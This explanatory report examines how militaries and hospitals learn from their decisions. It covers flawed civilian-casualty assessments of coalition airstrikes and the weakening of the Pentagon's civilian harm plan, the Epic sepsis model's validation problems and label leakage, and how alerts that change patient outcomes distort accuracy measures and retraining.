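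A video without bodies is weak evidence that nobody died. In Afghanistan in 2010, reviews of aerial video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them. Suppose that reviews miss deaths at that rate, about 90%, and that one strike in five kills a civilian, as in the Iraqi survey. Out of 1,000 strikes, 200 kill civilians, and reviewers see no civilian deaths in 181 of those or in any of the other 800. The chance that a strike killed a civilian when reviewers saw no deaths is 181 in 981, or 18%, compared with 20% before they watched the video. The 21 Afghan cases may not be typical, but even if reviews missed only half of the deadly strikes, the chance would be 11%.

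The written standard was whether civilian deaths were more likely than not. In practice, officers often treated video that showed no sign of civilian harm as a reason to reject a report. For strikes on buildings, reviewers tended to want positive proof from the military's own material, even though that material was the least likely to contain it.

### Matching a report to a strike

Many reports never reached video review because an officer first had to find a strike in the coalition's logs that matched the reported place and time. Khan found that more than half of the rejected reports failed at this linkage step, either because no logged strike matched or because too many did. About a quarter of the rejected reports were rejected because they lacked detail, such as an exact location or a 48-hour window.

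The logs were less reliable than the people using them believed. An Air Force captain who assessed allegations told Khan and Gopal that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" for where its weapons landed. Yet the coalition had uploaded a video of a direct hit on Qaiyara's water plant, and the analysts in Qatar still said it was unlikely to have hit the plant because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away. The coalition had also published a video of a hit on the town's main bridge, but the log showed only a strike on a truck 150 metres away. A spokesman explained that aircraft had struck several targets within an hour and the log included one of them.

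Matching could also fail because an officer did not know local customs. In January 2017, social media posts described a strike on a funeral in western Mosul. The officer searched the logs for strikes near the closest cemetery, found none and closed the case. But Muslims rarely hold funerals at cemeteries. The mourners had gathered at the dead man's house, where 11 people died. A video accompanying the posts showed the entrance to the house.

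Even when an internal assessment found probable civilian deaths, they could go unreported. In September 2015 the coalition bombed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul, killing four members of their family, and posted a video describing the target as a car-bomb factory. Five weeks later an internal assessment concluded that the strike had probably killed civilians and recommended a full investigation. The coalition left the deaths out of its public count for more than a year, an omission that a spokesman called "an administrative oversight". Razzo, who survived, spent much of that time trying to get an answer from American officials. When the coalition investigated, it concluded that its targeting process "remains sound".

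All of these cases began with a report. Without one, the coalition usually had nothing to assess. An airstrike in Qaiyara killed two children, aged eight and five, who were hiding under the stairs of their house. Until the journalists arrived, no public database listed the children's deaths and the coalition had not investigated them.

### A skewed record of mistakes

In more than half of the credible cases the military recorded, someone had walked or driven into the target area after the weapon was fired. Such deaths are easy to notice because the camera is pointing at the target at that moment, but they made up only 10% of the civilian casualties the military acknowledged.

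It is much harder to detect from above that civilians were mistaken for fighters, because a reviewer who believes the dead were fighters has no reason to report anything. In the Pentagon's records, misidentification accounted for 4% of cases. At the sites that Khan and colleagues visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Those sites were not a random sample, but one would expect visits on the ground to find a higher share. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, and a colleague had predicted in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 military study that misidentifications would be systematically undercounted with few troops on the ground.

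As in battle damage assessment, mistakes of this kind can go into the records as successes. A developer who used such records to test an AI targeting tool would count as correct some of the mistakes the tool was supposed to avoid.

The records were also hard to learn from. The assessment forms had no specific boxes for the causes of a fatal error, and the few fields for causes or lessons were mostly empty or redacted. Only a quarter of the credible cases included any further review, recommendations or lessons. Lewis tried to analyse the assessments together for the 2018 study and said almost all of the findings were cut.

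### Official and independent counts

The gap between official and outside counts continued after the war against ISIS wound down. The table shows civilian deaths attributed to the coalition in Iraq and to US operations in the other two countries. The 2019 figures appear in *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes* (Tritten, 2022).

| Place and period | Official count | Outside estimate |
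|---|---|---|
| Iraq, August 2014 to autumn 2017 | 466 | up to 3,000 (Airwars) |
| Syria, 2019 | 21 | 490 to 1,118 (Airwars) |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 | 559 (United Nations) |

Outside counts can be too high or too low. Airwars works largely from local news, social media and other organisations' reports, and grades each allegation by the strength of its sources. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, wrote in 2017 that its critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources. Airwars's director thought the group might be missing many deaths in Iraq, where local reporting was weak. The ground survey supports the director's view, at least for the places it covered.

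RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the Pentagon's procedures at the request of Congress. Michael McNerney, the review's lead author, told Tritten that Airwars's procedures were "very rigorous" and the military's "flawed by comparison". He also said that the military's estimates were far too low and damaged its credibility. The two sides hold complementary evidence, since the military knows where it meant to strike and has the video, while outsiders can talk to the neighbours. The American air commander in Qatar told Khan and Gopal in 2017 that the truth would take "a combination of both".

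The Pentagon still publishes an annual count of civilians killed in US operations. In August 2026 it acknowledged 153 such deaths in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The total leaves out everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. It also depends on how thoroughly the Pentagon looked for civilian deaths, and by 2025 it had lost many of the staff who did that work.

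### The rise and decline of the civilian harm plan

In January 2022, a month after Khan's articles appeared, the defense secretary ordered an overhaul. The resulting Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, published that August, had 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September 2025.

Much of the plan was meant to build the missing feedback loop. Assessment cells in the regional commands would examine reports of harm, and a shared data platform would store those reports and the investigations in a standard form. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would analyse them and pass on the lessons. Of the five steps from a result to a correction, the platform would have helped with recording and linkage, and the centre with analysis.

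The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found in May that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. The test was strict, since an action given to every command counted as complete only when the last command had finished. The department had made real progress until early 2025. It had issued a policy, opened the centre and hired staff, and the evaluators rated six or seven objectives "mostly complete" in February 2025 (their report gives both numbers). But that rating was generous, because it counted work that was on track, so an objective could be "mostly complete" with no finished actions.

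Some of the weaknesses predated any cuts. Most commands had set up assessment cells, but only a few had practised using them. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, had not given the cells minimum standards, such as a list of questions to answer or sources to consult. The data platform was officially on course to open in October 2025, but users who tested it had found it unusable.

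In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed closing or sharply reducing the centre. The Army also proposed scrapping the plan and the policy behind it. By April 2026 the defense secretary had announced no decision, but much of the department had acted as if the matter were settled. The Army stopped paying for the data platform, the steering committee stopped meeting, and the centre lost its leaders and many of its staff. One command had largely given up its civilian harm work by March 2025, less than a year before the Minab strike.

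Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, cites current and former officials who believed the programme would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians over the following year. Nobody set up a way to find out whether they were right. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for judging the plan's effects, but the Pentagon rejected the recommendation.

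### The dispute over the law

Two federal laws still apply. A note to section 134 of Title 10 of the US Code requires a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. The policy must cover, among other things, uniform standards for recording data, a publicly available way to submit allegations, and the sharing of lessons. Section 184 requires the Defense Department to operate the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal section 184.

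The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, which the first law requires it to have, because it lacked many of the necessary people and tools. The data platform alone was meant to serve three of the nine purposes the law sets for the centre. The Inspector General recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but did not find that the department had broken either law.

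Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, argued that the department had obeyed one law by appointing the required official and another by keeping the centre open with full-time staff. The evaluators replied that the official must also make sure the policy does what the law lists, and that the centre has specific tasks to perform. The evaluators' argument is stronger, because an office can have staff and still be unable to do its job.

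The Joint Staff objected to much of the rest. It said the steering committee had completed the first objective by December 2024 and the department continued to meet its legal requirements. It asked the evaluators to delete their criticism of the committee's oversight, because its staff had checked the commands' progress reports and demanded documents as proof. It also refused to speed up its five-phase process for sharing lessons, saying haste would make the lessons worse.

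The evaluators made some clarifications but kept their conclusions, saying the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence. Policy officials had denied the evaluators access to the tracking system and refused to let them observe a committee meeting, and one official said the system's data were incomplete and inaccurate. There was less disagreement about the effects of the cuts. Joint Staff officials themselves warned that losing the money and staff would make it harder to respond to civilian harm and would raise the risk of failed strikes.

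Both of the report's recommendations remained unresolved when it came out. Colby's office expected to finish reviewing the department's policy by the end of 2026.

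## The Epic sepsis alert and the late discovery of its errors

An AI model that warns of sepsis had been on the market for about three years and had reached hundreds of American hospitals before a large independent test found that it missed most cases. This happened even though hospitals can find out how their decisions turned out more easily than air forces can. Patients are in the building, nurses and laboratories record their condition all day, and the same computer system can hold both the model's warnings and what happened afterwards.

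Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection, in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Prompt antibiotics and fluids lower the risk of death, so a warning a few hours before doctors would otherwise notice it could save lives.

### How a score becomes an alert

Epic Systems sells the medical record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model as part of that software. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model uses data from a patient's record to score the patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each item of data by a fixed weight and converts the total into a score. One input was whether the patient was getting antibiotics.

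Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but produces more false alarms. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, chose 6. If a patient's scores there run 2, 1, 3, 4 and 13, the fifth score triggers the alert, and a nurse or doctor decides whether to examine her, order tests or start treatment.

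Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Those figures described other hospitals' patients, so to find out how well the model worked on its own patients, a hospital had to compare the scores with a record of who later developed sepsis.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at Michigan Medicine, published an independent test of the model in June 2021 with Andrew Wong and other colleagues. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The AUROC was 0.63 when counting only the scores from before a patient met the definition of sepsis.

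At a threshold of 6, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). The other 843 cases triggered alerts, giving a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Singh made the same point in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

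Many of the 843 correct alerts would have given doctors little new information, because 660 of those patients received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183, who did not, which is one patient for every 38 alerts when false alerts are included.

### Why sepsis is hard to label

Epic's figures and Michigan's differ partly because they labelled sepsis cases differently. Sepsis has no single recorded moment of onset. Singh explained that doctors can be certain afterwards that a patient had sepsis, but that it is often unclear at the time. Anyone who tests a model therefore has to decide which patients had sepsis and when it started.

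For its first model, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. More importantly, clinicians miss some cases of sepsis, and a label that depends on their response can't include those cases. Michigan's definition was closer to those of two federal health agencies and combined diagnosis codes or surveillance criteria with signs such as organ failure. The disagreement was over what counted as sepsis and when it began; Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated.

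A model can also get credit for a doctor's suspicion. Here is an invented case:

1. At 2.00 pm a doctor thinks a patient looks infected and orders a blood culture and antibiotics.
2. The orders enter the record. At 2.20 pm the model's score rises from 4 to 9, and an alert appears.
3. At 4.00 pm laboratory results show that the patient's kidneys are failing, and she now meets the definition of sepsis.
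4. An analyst later compares the times and counts a correct warning, 1 hour and 40 minutes before onset.

The alert came before the recorded onset but 20 minutes after the doctor had acted. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the outcome has leaked into the data the model uses to predict it. A hospital could collect thousands of such warnings, link every one to the right patient and conclude that the model worked well.

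A correct alert can also be recorded as a false alarm when nobody suspects sepsis. A widely used definition, Sepsis-3, requires organ damage and a suspected infection, and analysts usually infer the suspicion from orders for a culture and antibiotics. A patient who has sepsis but never gets those orders is recorded as not having it, even if the model flagged her. This is a version of the selective labels problem, and it hides the patients for whom an early warning would be most valuable.

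Even for patients who do get treatment, the recorded onset may be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes drawn from eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Eight cases is a small sample, but the results suggest that a model could warn doctors several hours before the official onset and still do so after they would have started treatment.

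### Removing the doctors' head start

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for leakage by discarding every prediction made after clinicians had begun to act. The study covered 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. It treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) as a sign that someone had recognised the problem. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

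| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

All three rows describe the same model, hospital and patients, but the model looks good in the first row and no better than guessing in the last. The hospital wanted to find sepsis that doctors had not yet noticed, and only the last row comes close to measuring that.

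Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) likened the model's accuracy before treatment to a coin toss.

Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole fall, because prediction is also harder early in a stay, when the record contains less. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall in Epic's model fits the leakage explanation, but the difficulty of predicting early may have caused more of that fall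 than leakage did.

The cut-off may also have been too strict, since doctors sometimes order a lactate test without strongly suspecting sepsis, and this test was the first relevant order in nearly half of the cases. When only orders for antibiotics or fluids were counted, the AUROC before the first such order was 0.55, a little better than guessing but far below what Epic had reported.

### Epic's replies

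Epic disputed the 2021 test. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. It also said they had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wanted to flag more patients but not ordinary ward staff. And it pointed to the 183 patients whom the model might have caught in real use.

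The argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases at a threshold of 6 and would have missed more. The threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Epic's argument about tuning is stronger, because adjusting a model to local patients can improve it. But a hospital can't tune a model properly unless it compares the model's scores with what happened to its patients, and many hospitals had not done this.

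After the 2024 test, Epic replied that several organisations had published studies of the same model in clinical use that found benefits for patients. This is a more serious objection, because accuracy is only a means to better care. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial in its emergency department. When staff could see the warnings, flagged patients got antibiotics sooner and on average spent more days alive and out of hospital. The Epic executive in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* put the time saved at almost an hour.

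The results of the trial and the Michigan tests can both be right, because an alert may get antibiotics to the patient faster even if it gives the doctor no new information, particularly if it also goes to a pharmacist, as it did at MetroHealth. The benefit would then depend heavily on how the hospital uses the alert, so other hospitals may not get the same benefit. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

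### The revised model

Epic released a second version in August 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun development in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results were published. Their publication therefore cannot have prompted the revision, although it may have influenced it.

The new version uses a different method, a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients. Epic also switched its label to Sepsis-3, which it said did not exist when it developed the first model. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the development work used data from 2013 to 2015. Epic's explanation is therefore plausible for that work, but Sepsis-3 came out in 2016, two years before the first model's release.

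Meanwhile, more hospitals had tested the original model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Nine of the sites came from a study of one hospital network. In that study, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic told TechTarget that the review mostly covered its first-generation models and that outsiders had since validated the new one (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*).

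Epic's updated sepsis model is clearly better than the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan and MetroHealth. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90, passing the kind of test that the old version had failed.

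False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The results exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model cannot make reliable predictions for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

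Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their label depends on clinicians' orders and so omits sepsis that nobody treated. The alerts were also live during the study, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics could have helped create the label that counted it as correct. The researchers found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests this effect was small. They did not measure whether the new model reduced deaths.

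Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem of live alerts by using 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, from a period when the new model was running but staff could not see its scores. Judged by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUROC of 0.86, in line with the other results.

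Tuttle and colleagues also tested, hour by hour, whether a recent high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, because a patient who stays for five days gets about 480 scores and a nurse has to deal with alerts as they come. On that measure the AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 when they counted by patient.

They argue that the usual method overstates the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, the method used the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis mostly went home within hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got better results, 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window. All four of their sites had retrained the model on local patients, which Tufts had not done, and this may explain much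 of the difference.

Epic reported that by August 2025, 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new version of the model for live predictions. More than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan results and three years after its replacement came out. Those organisations had not taken the last of the five steps, in which someone with authority changes the model. They may have had reasons to wait, since retraining takes staff and data, but a published finding of error had not been enough to make them switch.

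### How many hospitals check their models

The Epic model received unusual attention because so many hospitals had it and a university with the right data chose to evaluate it. The best evidence on how often hospitals check predictive models more generally comes from an annual American Hospital Association survey, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their medical record system, and 79% of those reported some evaluation or monitoring after putting a model into use.

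The 79% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a hospital that monitored one of its 20 models counts towards it. Only 58% of hospitals with predictive AI monitored all or most of their models, and another 20% monitored some or a few. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports only the 58% as the share of hospitals that monitored their models, so two accounts of the same survey can give quite different impressions.

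The 71% figure leaves out "don't know" answers. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) counted them as "no" in the 2025 survey and found that 57% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their record systems. Because the survey questions had also changed, the lower figure is weak evidence that use fell.

Asked about monitoring, 18% of hospitals with predictive AI answered "don't know". They appear to be counted in the total, since 79% reported some monitoring, which leaves just 3% for hospitals that monitored nothing. Among hospitals that gave a definite answer, about 96% reported some monitoring. But the survey asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, the results of any monitoring are probably not reaching everyone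 who needs them.

Of the hospitals surveyed, 51% responded. Chang and colleagues gave more weight to responses from the kinds of hospital that were less likely to reply, based on traits such as size and region. This weighting can't correct the results if more careful hospitals were more likely to answer a survey about how careful they are.

There were large differences between types of hospital in the share that monitored all or most of their models:

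| Hospitals with the lower share | | Hospitals with the higher share | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 38% | Part of a multi-hospital system | 62% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 47% | All others | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 53% | 400 beds or more | 65% |
| Government-owned | 48% | For-profit | 81% |
| Other record software vendors | 49% | Market-leading vendor | 63% |

Even the higher shares may overstate how many hospitals evaluated models on their own data, because the question also counted data from "your hospital or health system". One central team could do a single evaluation, and every hospital in its group could answer yes. The old Epic model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 within one network of nine hospitals, and an average across a network like that would hide the hospitals where the model barely worked.

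Paige Nong and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the 2023 survey. MedTech Dive reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and *Moving beyond the benchmarks* adds that 44% had checked for bias. Such checks were more common at hospitals that had built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Nong's team suggested that other hospitals might lack money, technical skill or a financial incentive, might underestimate the possible harm, or might think nobody required them to check.

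These hospitals are also the most likely to depend on someone else's test. A small rural hospital that buys a model it cannot evaluate has to trust the vendor's figures or a study from a large teaching hospital with very different patients. But the share of hospitals that had checked accuracy for all or most of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024.

None of these figures shows how often hospitals link a model's predictions to what happened to patients. The survey asked about "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" without defining it. A hospital could answer yes because it counts how many alerts nurses dismiss, which is process feedback, or because it checks that the software is running. The question on accuracy was more specific and gave as an example sensitivity, which requires a label. But a hospital could have compared every Epic score up to discharge with its own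 sepsis records, found an AUROC of 0.87, and truthfully reported that it had checked the model's accuracy.

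## Hospital alerts that change the outcomes they predict

A hospital can misjudge its model even if it links every alert to what happened to the patient afterwards, because the treatment that an alert prompts can change the outcome. When treatment prevents the predicted event, a correct warning looks like a false alarm, and this happens more often as treatment improves.

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Its model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Treatment then prevents 40 of the 80 from deteriorating.

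| | If nobody acted on the alerts | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100, or 80% | 40 of 60, or 67% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The model flags the same people in both columns, so it is as good as before, but every measure of its accuracy falls because the alerts prevented the predicted outcome in 40 patients.

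The hospital sees only the right-hand column, which could also mean that the patients had changed, only 60 of them would ever have deteriorated, and the treatment did nothing. The records would be identical in both cases, but the hospital should keep the alerts if they saved 40 people and rethink them if they saved nobody. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations, because if they usually do, a fall in accuracy may be a sign of success. This helps, but clinicians can follow the recommendations and still give a treatment that doesn't work.

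### Retraining on treated patients

The usual advice when a model's accuracy falls is to retrain it on recent records. Suppose the hospital above alerts staff whenever the predicted risk is at least 30% and retrains the model after every 1,000 patients, using only the latest records.

| Period | Predicted risk in the high-risk group | Alerts | Patients who deteriorate | Recorded rate in the high-risk group |
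|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 200 | 60 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 100 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 200 | 60 | 20% |

In period 2 the retrained model predicts a 20% risk for the high-risk group, which is below the threshold, so nobody gets an alert and 40 more people deteriorate. Retraining on those records brings the alerts back. The hospital could avoid this cycle by always flagging the 200 patients with the highest scores, because the group still ranks above everyone else (20% against 2.5%). But if treatment had prevented 76 of the 80 events, the recorded rate would be 4 in 200, or 2%, and a retrained model would rank the sickest patients below everyone else.

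Mixing in older records would soften the effect but make the model less current. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) notes that a team should generally train on the most recent data, but that earlier risk scores have contaminated those data.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) estimated the damage in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They trained models on real records, then changed some of the recorded outcomes as if doctors had acted on the predictions and saved the patient.

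They first retrained a model that predicted death after admission to intensive care. Even when acting on its predictions saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths it correctly predicted, one round of retraining cut the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. With each version set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 44% to 27%, meaning that the share of survivors wrongly flagged rose from 56% to 73%. The losses levelled off after two or three rounds.

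Saved lives may not explain all of this. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model rated as safe, and that 1% of those it had rightly left unflagged would die as a result. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, this adds about four deaths, nearly as many as the four or five lives saved. Deaths among healthy-looking patients especially reduce specificity, because the model must then flag many more such patients to catch 90% of deaths. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining can impair a model even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

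Acting on one model's predictions can also distort the data used to train another. Of 1,074 deaths in one set of training data, 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. When acting on a kidney model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. A new model for predicting death, trained on the remaining data, had a specificity of 54% instead of 63%, although its AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

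Running the kidney and death models side by side caused a more immediate problem, because when staff act on one prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other prediction may no longer apply. Out of 23,053 predictions, 259 became invalid when staff acted on 10% of the correct ones, and 12,803 when they acted on 75%. Vaid and colleagues therefore recommend making new predictions after every change in treatment, which costs money because it requires new measurements.

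The researchers tried two ways to repair the damaged records. One was to add a marker for patients whose predictions staff had acted on, but the retrained models relied on the marker too heavily. The other was to drop those patients, which leaves fewer examples of the illness the model is meant to detect. Neither fully restored the lost accuracy, and both require a record of which predictions staff acted on. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid urging health systems to start tracking those actions promptly.

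The size of the loss in a real hospital is still unknown, because the simulation fixed how often acting on a prediction saved someone, while real treatments work better for some patients than for others. Leaving a model unchanged is not safe either, since patients and medical practice change.

### A harmful model that looks accurate

An alert can also harm patients and appear to perform better as a result. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for the patients expected to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the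 centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

With invented numbers, the result looks like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A committee that looked only at accuracy would see this as an improvement. In the earlier example, an alert that spared 40 patients lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.75.

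A rise in AUROC can therefore mean benefit or harm, depending on whom the hospital treats now and whom it treated before. If it used to treat nobody and now treats those at high risk of a bad event, a rise means harm and a fall means benefit. If it used to treat everybody and now treats only those at high risk, the reverse is true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these rules for a simple case, in which the model adds one yes-or-no feature and the old policy treated all patients alike. They recommend using the rules only to work out afterwards whether a model used without proper testing did harm.

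Calibration is a more sensitive check. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients with a predicted survival of 40% do survive. At the cancer centre, a calibration check would reveal that patients with fast-growing tumours had a predicted survival of 40% but an actual survival of 20%. But any useful model also creates such gaps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, either it changed no treatments or the changes made no difference to outcomes.

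Retraining removes this warning sign. The new version predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which is correct as long as the centre keeps withholding radiotherapy. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar problem with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical case, doctors withhold ECMO from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors refuse such patients ECMO and more of them die, so the next version of the model predicts 0%. If better ECMO machines could by then save some of these patients, the hospital would not find out.

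A prediction can keep doctors from learning whether treatment would have worked, even when it doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death confirms the prediction but provides no evidence that treatment would have failed. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts such cases as self-fulfilling too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Those patients' outcomes are valuable evidence, but doctors probably kept treating them because something about them looked hopeful.

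### Finding a fair comparison

To tell whether an alert helps or harms patients, a hospital needs to know what would have happened to similar patients without it. A hospital can make this comparison in several ways.

| Remedy | Source of the comparison | Main cost | Ethical objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | Wards or hospitals working without the model | Many wards must take part, because wards differ | Everyone on those wards goes without a warning that might help |
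| Randomly silenced alerts | Flagged patients whose alerts the software hides at random | Staff who see other alerts may change how they treat everyone | The hospital holds a warning about a particular patient and hides it |
| Staggered rollout | Hospitals waiting their turn, in random order | The comparison ends once every hospital has the model | Some patients miss out because of the delay |
| Causal adjustment | Similar patients whom doctors did not treat | Detailed treatment records and statistical expertise | Nobody loses an alert, but a wrong answer could harm later patients |

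Randomly hiding some alerts is the most direct way to measure both the model's accuracy and the alerts' benefit. If the hospital in the first example hid one alert in ten, about eight of the 20 patients whose alerts were hidden would deteriorate (40%), compared with 20% of the 180 whose alerts staff saw. The 40% is the model's actual positive predictive value, and the difference between the two rates is the benefit of the alerts. The hidden cases also provide records for retraining that the alerts haven't affected.

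Hiding the alerts means that about four people deteriorate who would have been spared if their alerts had been shown. With only 20 patients, the estimate is also imprecise, since eight events are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Hiding more alerts would make the estimate more precise but cause more avoidable harm.

This objection is weaker before anyone has shown that the alerts help, because they may lead to needless antibiotics or distract staff from sicker patients. Once a trial has shown a benefit, a permanent holdout group is much harder to defend, even though the hospital still needs new comparisons as its patients and treatments change. The hospital could hide only alerts that barely cross the threshold, but it would then learn little about the patients at greatest risk.

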